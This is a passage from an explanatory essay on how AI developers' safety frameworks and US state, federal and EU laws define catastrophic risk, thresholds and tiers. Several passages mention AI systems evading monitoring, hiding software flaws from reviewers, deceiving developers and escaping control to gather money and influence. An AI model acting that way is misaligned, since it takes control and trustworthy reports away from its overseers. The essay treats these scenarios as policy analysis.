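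### Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 set four criteria for the outcomes Meta would plan against. There had to be a plausible route to the outcome. It had to be catastrophic, meaning it would have large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects on humanity. It had to be "net new", meaning people couldn't already cause it with existing tools. And it had to be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Meta gave no death toll. The last criterion, like Anthropic's early condition about direct causes, makes it hard to include damage that builds up slowly and can still be reversed.

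Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) uses the term "severe harm", as OpenAI does, but attaches no number to it, so the two companies' uses of the term are not interchangeable. The framework relies instead on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of such harm.

### Why a death toll does not set the threshold

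Google DeepMind doesn't need a numerical threshold for harm because the size of a harm doesn't determine when safeguards should begin. A model's ability leads to a mass killing only if somebody wants to carry out an attack, obtains the materials and gets past any defences, and each of these steps is uncertain. Suppose one ability raises the yearly chance of an attack with 10,000 deaths by one in a hundred, and another raises it by one in a hundred thousand. The first adds 100 expected deaths a year and the second adds 0.1. Both create some risk of a catastrophe as Anthropic's version 1.0 defines it, but the definition doesn't specify which of them calls for safeguards.

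The company must also decide how much the user's expertise matters. In OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model that helped experts create a known biological or chemical threat was a "medium" risk. The risk was "high" if the model could help someone who had taken an introductory biology course to do the same, and "critical" if it could help anyone, even if the weapon and the number of people it could kill were identical.

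Companies also use different baselines to judge how much a model contributes to risk. OpenAI now measures the help a novice gets against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A later baseline is likely to make a new model's contribution look smaller.

OpenAI's documents show how loosely the two parts of a framework are connected. Between 2023 and 2026 the harm in the definition shrank enormously, while the abilities in its upper levels barely changed:

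| | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the definition | Severe harm to or death of "many" people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |
| Biology, second-highest level | Someone with basic training can create a known threat, or an expert can develop a new one | Someone with a basic technical background can create a known threat |
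| Biology, highest level | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, anyone can create a known one, or the model can run the whole process | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can run the whole process |
| Hacking, highest level | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software, or plans and carries out novel attacks alone | The model does so in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks alone |

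OpenAI probably kept its existing capability thresholds and added a legal definition to them. If it had based the thresholds on the amount of harm, lowering that amount from hundreds of billions of dollars to one billion should have made them cover much weaker abilities.

Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research without reference to harm. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have to do with automation. To illustrate the doubling, Anthropic supposes that effective computing power, which counts both more hardware and better algorithms, normally grows ninefold in a year. Doubling the rate of progress would then produce two years' gains in one, or about 81-fold growth. The worry is that all the other dangers on Anthropic's list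 could then arrive very quickly.

In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic had met one of the most important thresholds in a policy on catastrophic risk without finding that any particular model could cause a catastrophe.

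Ratings based on a model's abilities can also understate the harm it could do. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, welcomed OpenAI's admission that research on catastrophic risk had fallen short. But a serious criticism in 2023 was that a model could kill everyone without reaching "critical", the top level. OpenAI rated each category of risk separately, so a model rated "high" in hacking, biology, persuasion and autonomy was still only "high" overall, even though OpenAI acknowledged that the categories were likely to interact. OpenAI could not release such a model unless safeguards lowered the risk to "medium", but it could continue developing it.

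OpenAI's partial reply was that it intended the categories as "tripwires" for every catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and it promised to keep looking for dangers it had missed. But a tripwire helps only if the company acts at the level where the danger begins.

Later versions reduce the problem but don't remove it. Since 2025, OpenAI has required safeguards before it releases a model at the "high" level. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it also commits to judging the remaining risk as a whole, and it says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. But a model that reliably evades monitoring and can hide software flaws from expert reviewers falls in the second of the three tiers for loss of control. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

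Anthropic's current threshold for misaligned systems comes closer to answering the criticism because it depends on a model's access as well as its capabilities. A model with only "moderate capacity" for independent action and subterfuge can meet the threshold if people rely on the model heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets.

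## How laws define catastrophic risk

In December 2022, the US Congress defined both "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The act requires the Department of Homeland Security to report every ten years on these risks, such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and threats from emerging technologies. State legislators who later wrote laws for frontier AI models dropped the word "global" and set a far lower threshold for what counts as catastrophic.

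### The federal Act of 2022

The Act, now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". This is close to Bostrom and Ćirković's loose definition from 2008, but without their example figures. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Scholars usually define it more broadly. Bostrom would count a permanent worldwide dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, but under the Act it would be at most a global catastrophe, because people would survive it.

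The Act also has a combined category, "global catastrophic and existential threats", which legislators widened as the bill progressed. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the version introduced that June, covered only threats that could significantly harm or destroy civilisation worldwide, or cause human extinction. Under the final Act, "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" is enough, and the definition doesn't require the failure to be global. A long collapse of the American power grid might therefore qualify.

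The Act has a separate term for smaller disasters, "catastrophic incident", which it defines as an incident that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in "an area". A severe hurricane could be a catastrophic incident without posing any global catastrophic risk. Congress thus distinguished two meanings of "catastrophic" that writers on AI often conflate.

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried out the first assessment under the Act for RAND, a research organisation. They repeated the Act's distinction between global catastrophic and existential risk, and included a chapter on AI. Such an assessment can use loose definitions because no company has to obey them. State legislators wanted to impose duties on AI developers, so they needed a definition that developers could apply to their own models and courts could enforce.

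### California's move from "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

In 2024 the Californian state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, lists four kinds of critical harm:

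- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an AI model that acts on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

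The bill gave no number for "mass casualties", and its last category was open-ended. The committee was considering extinction as well as smaller disasters. It quoted a letter from current and former AI company employees about a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", and called the bill a strong framework for oversight given that danger. One of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was affiliated with the group that had published the extinction statement a year earlier.

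Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents. These duties are lighter than those in SB 1047, although the new bill replaced the term "critical harm" with the more dramatic "catastrophic risk".

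The definition also changed while SB 53 was going through the legislature. The table uses the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for the July draft.

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53, final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| People | "Mass casualties" | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
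| Money | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Number of events | For cyberattacks, one incident or several related ones | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any on critical infrastructure | Any that a model carries out or assists | Only those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight |
| Harms outside the list | Included if comparably grave | Excluded | Excluded |

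Legislators widened the definition by halving the number of people who must be harmed, but their other changes after July narrowed it. If a criminal gang used a frontier model to plan a cyberattack, directed it at every step and caused $2 billion of damage, the July draft would have covered the attack because the model assisted in it. The final law probably wouldn't, because people supervised the model throughout.

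Nobody has fully explained in public why the threshold changed from 100 people to 50. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told Wiener at a hearing that every life is sacred and that a hundred "seems like a lot", according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Wiener's communications director said, "We had to pick a number." Wiener's staff declined to explain the late amendments to the newspaper. Bauer-Kahan's objection is a reason for a lower number, but not for 50 in particular. Neither remark links the figure to what AI models can do or to any threshold in the scholarly literature.

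### What counts under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will "materially contribute" to large-scale harm. The model need not be the only cause, or even the main one. To reach that scale, more than 50 people must die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses must exceed $1 billion. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

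- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that people could find in a similar form from a source other than this general kind of AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share value doesn't count as property damage. Under the federal exclusion, if the armed forces' lawful use of a frontier model led to a war, the risk would fall outside the definition however many people died.

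Under SB 53, a risk can be catastrophic even if nobody would die. An incident with 51 serious injuries would be enough, as would one that hurt nobody and destroyed $1.1 billion of property. People often report, however, that the law concerns disasters with at least 50 deaths. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote of "more than 50 deaths" in the summary of its September 2025 analysis, although it gave the full definition two pages later. Johnson, in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, came closer with "death or injury of 50 or more people", but minor injuries don't count and exactly 50 victims would be too few. Because the law defines a risk rather than an event, a developer's duties apply even before anything has gone wrong.

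California's SB 53 sets lower thresholds than Bostrom and Ćirković did, and the gap is far larger for bodily harm than for economic loss. Its threshold of 50 people is one two-hundredth of the 10,000 deaths they considered too few for a global catastrophe, and it counts serious injuries as well as deaths. Its $1 billion damage threshold is a tenth of the $10 billion they considered too little. Their figures equal $1 million of damage per death, both for the disaster they excluded and for the one they included, compared with $20 million per person killed or seriously injured in SB 53.

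California's definition also differs from the scholarly ones in the kind of harm it covers. Suppose that over 20 years governments and companies hand one decision after another to AI systems, until people can no longer take the power back. Many scholars would call this an existential catastrophe, and it resembles the accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes. But it might involve no single incident, deaths or property damage, and the models would not have evaded human control, because people would have given it up voluntarily. SB 53 would therefore not treat the possibility as a catastrophic risk.

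Suppose a model gives a terrorist group expert help with an engineered virus, and the virus kills everyone. The release is a single incident, and help with a biological weapon is on the list, so the definition covers human extinction. But it puts extinction in the same category as an attack that seriously injures 51 people.

A case would be harder to classify if a model escaped its developer's control and spent months acquiring money and influence, causing many smaller harms along the way. The law's definitions don't include "incident", so a court would have to decide whether this was one incident or several. The phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" in the July draft would have covered the case more clearly.

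SB 53's reporting rules partly fill this gap. Developers must report any loss of control of a model that causes even one death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get round their monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The authorities might therefore learn about a loss of control long before it had harmed 50 people. But the duty to report deception that injures nobody still depends on the definition of catastrophic risk.

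The legislature's findings at the start of SB 53 name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as sources of catastrophic risk, but don't mention extinction. The committee that examined the bill did quote the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI in its September analysis, so lawmakers knew about that risk when they passed a law with a low threshold for catastrophic risk.

### New York and Illinois

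The New York legislature's original version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also used the term "critical harm". According to Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), this version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of its text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that used much of California's text but kept several of New York's provisions.

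Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the same three pathways. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, does too. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

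The three states differ more in what they require of developers than in how they define catastrophic risk. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days under California's law and within 72 hours under New York's and Illinois's. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes this as the first such requirement.

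A shared definition lets a company use one risk assessment in all three states. But their agreement is weak evidence that 50 is the right threshold, because New York and Illinois took the number from California's text. Any gap in California's wording, such as its treatment of gradual harm, now exists in all three states.

California has no regular review of the number either. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). Officials in New York and Illinois will be able to recommend changes to any part of their laws in annual reports, which start in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

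### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. The term means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be a risk that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", as the Act is quoted by Emergo by UL, a medical-device consultancy. For instance, a flaw in one model could spread to hundreds of products that other companies have built on it.

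The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Companies choose whether to sign it. Those that do must identify systemic risks in two ways. They draw up a list of risks that their model could pose, study the nature and sources of each, and decide which are systemic. They must also assess certain specified risks whatever that exercise shows. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four of these:

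- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation.

Risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, are not among the four. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, notes that they appear in a different appendix, among the broad types of risk from which developers draw up their own lists. A company must therefore always assess whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but must assess discrimination as a systemic risk only if it decides that discrimination by its model would be one.

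This order of priority is open to dispute. A very broad definition could require so many assessments that developers have less time for the worst dangers. The AI Act also already has separate rules for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring. Specialists have a clearer idea of what to test for in the four specified risks, although the EU's Joint Research Centre says the safety benchmarks for them are still being developed.

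The Act's definition includes fundamental rights alongside public safety, and a voluntary code cannot remove them. The Commission also named risks to fundamental rights among its examples of systemic risk, in a press release that ASIS International quotes. A model that millions of employers use to screen applicants could do widespread harm without any dramatic event. The Code does include risks to rights, so the disagreement is over who should decide when such a risk is serious enough to need a full assessment, a decision the developer currently makes.

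The EU's definition of systemic risk doesn't require a single incident, so it could cover a slow loss of human control that affects society as a whole, which the American state laws don't cover. But this broader definition gives no figure for what counts as a "significant" effect, so two companies could disagree about whether an effect qualifies.

### The case for and against a low threshold

A judge can count victims and add up the cost of repairs, but can't establish whether humanity would have recovered from a disaster that hasn't happened. A judge could also count victims in the millions, but a law that applied only after a disaster of that size would come too late to be of much use. The main argument for a low threshold is that the same capability can lead to both small and large disasters. If a model can guide an amateur through making a weapon that injures 60 people, the developer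 and the authorities should know this before someone uses a similar model to make a worse weapon.

The duties in SB 53 are also light, so a definition that covers too many risks does little harm. A large developer has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its assessments and report incidents, but the law doesn't ban a model for posing such a risk. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, called this approach "evidence-generating policy". A fixed definition also helps with enforcement, because SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Such statements would be much harder to challenge if each company could define the term itself.

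The San Francisco Public Press calculated that SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million comes to $20,000 per death in a disaster that kills 50 people. But the fine is for breaking the law's rules, so a company that followed them would owe no fine under SB 53 even if its model contributed to a disaster, although other laws might make it liable. People who want developers to pay for the harm they cause therefore have reason to find the law weak, but raising the casualty threshold would not help them.

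The law firm Burgher Gray doubts that developers can test for such harms. Writing about the original RAISE Act, it argued that mass casualties result from complicated interactions between AI systems, users and the real world, which nobody can reproduce in an isolated test environment. This is a fair criticism of any law that relies on tests to predict the number of deaths. Developers can still measure capabilities, such as whether a model helps novices plan the steps of an attack, and then estimate the harm that might follow. SB 53 relies on this approach. It sets how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but leaves each large developer to define the capability thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous.

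A more serious objection is that a low threshold groups very unequal risks together. An attack that injures 60 people and the extinction of humanity might both be catastrophic risks under SB 53, but the attack is easier to study and more likely to occur, so a company could spend most of its effort on it. The word "material" could make this worse, because the law doesn't define it. If a court took it to mean "fairly likely", an improbable disaster might not count even if it would kill everyone.

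Developers can avoid some of this confusion by using several tiers of capability thresholds in their published plans, which SB 53 allows but doesn't require. A company could then treat a model that might help to kill 60 people differently from one that might help to kill billions.
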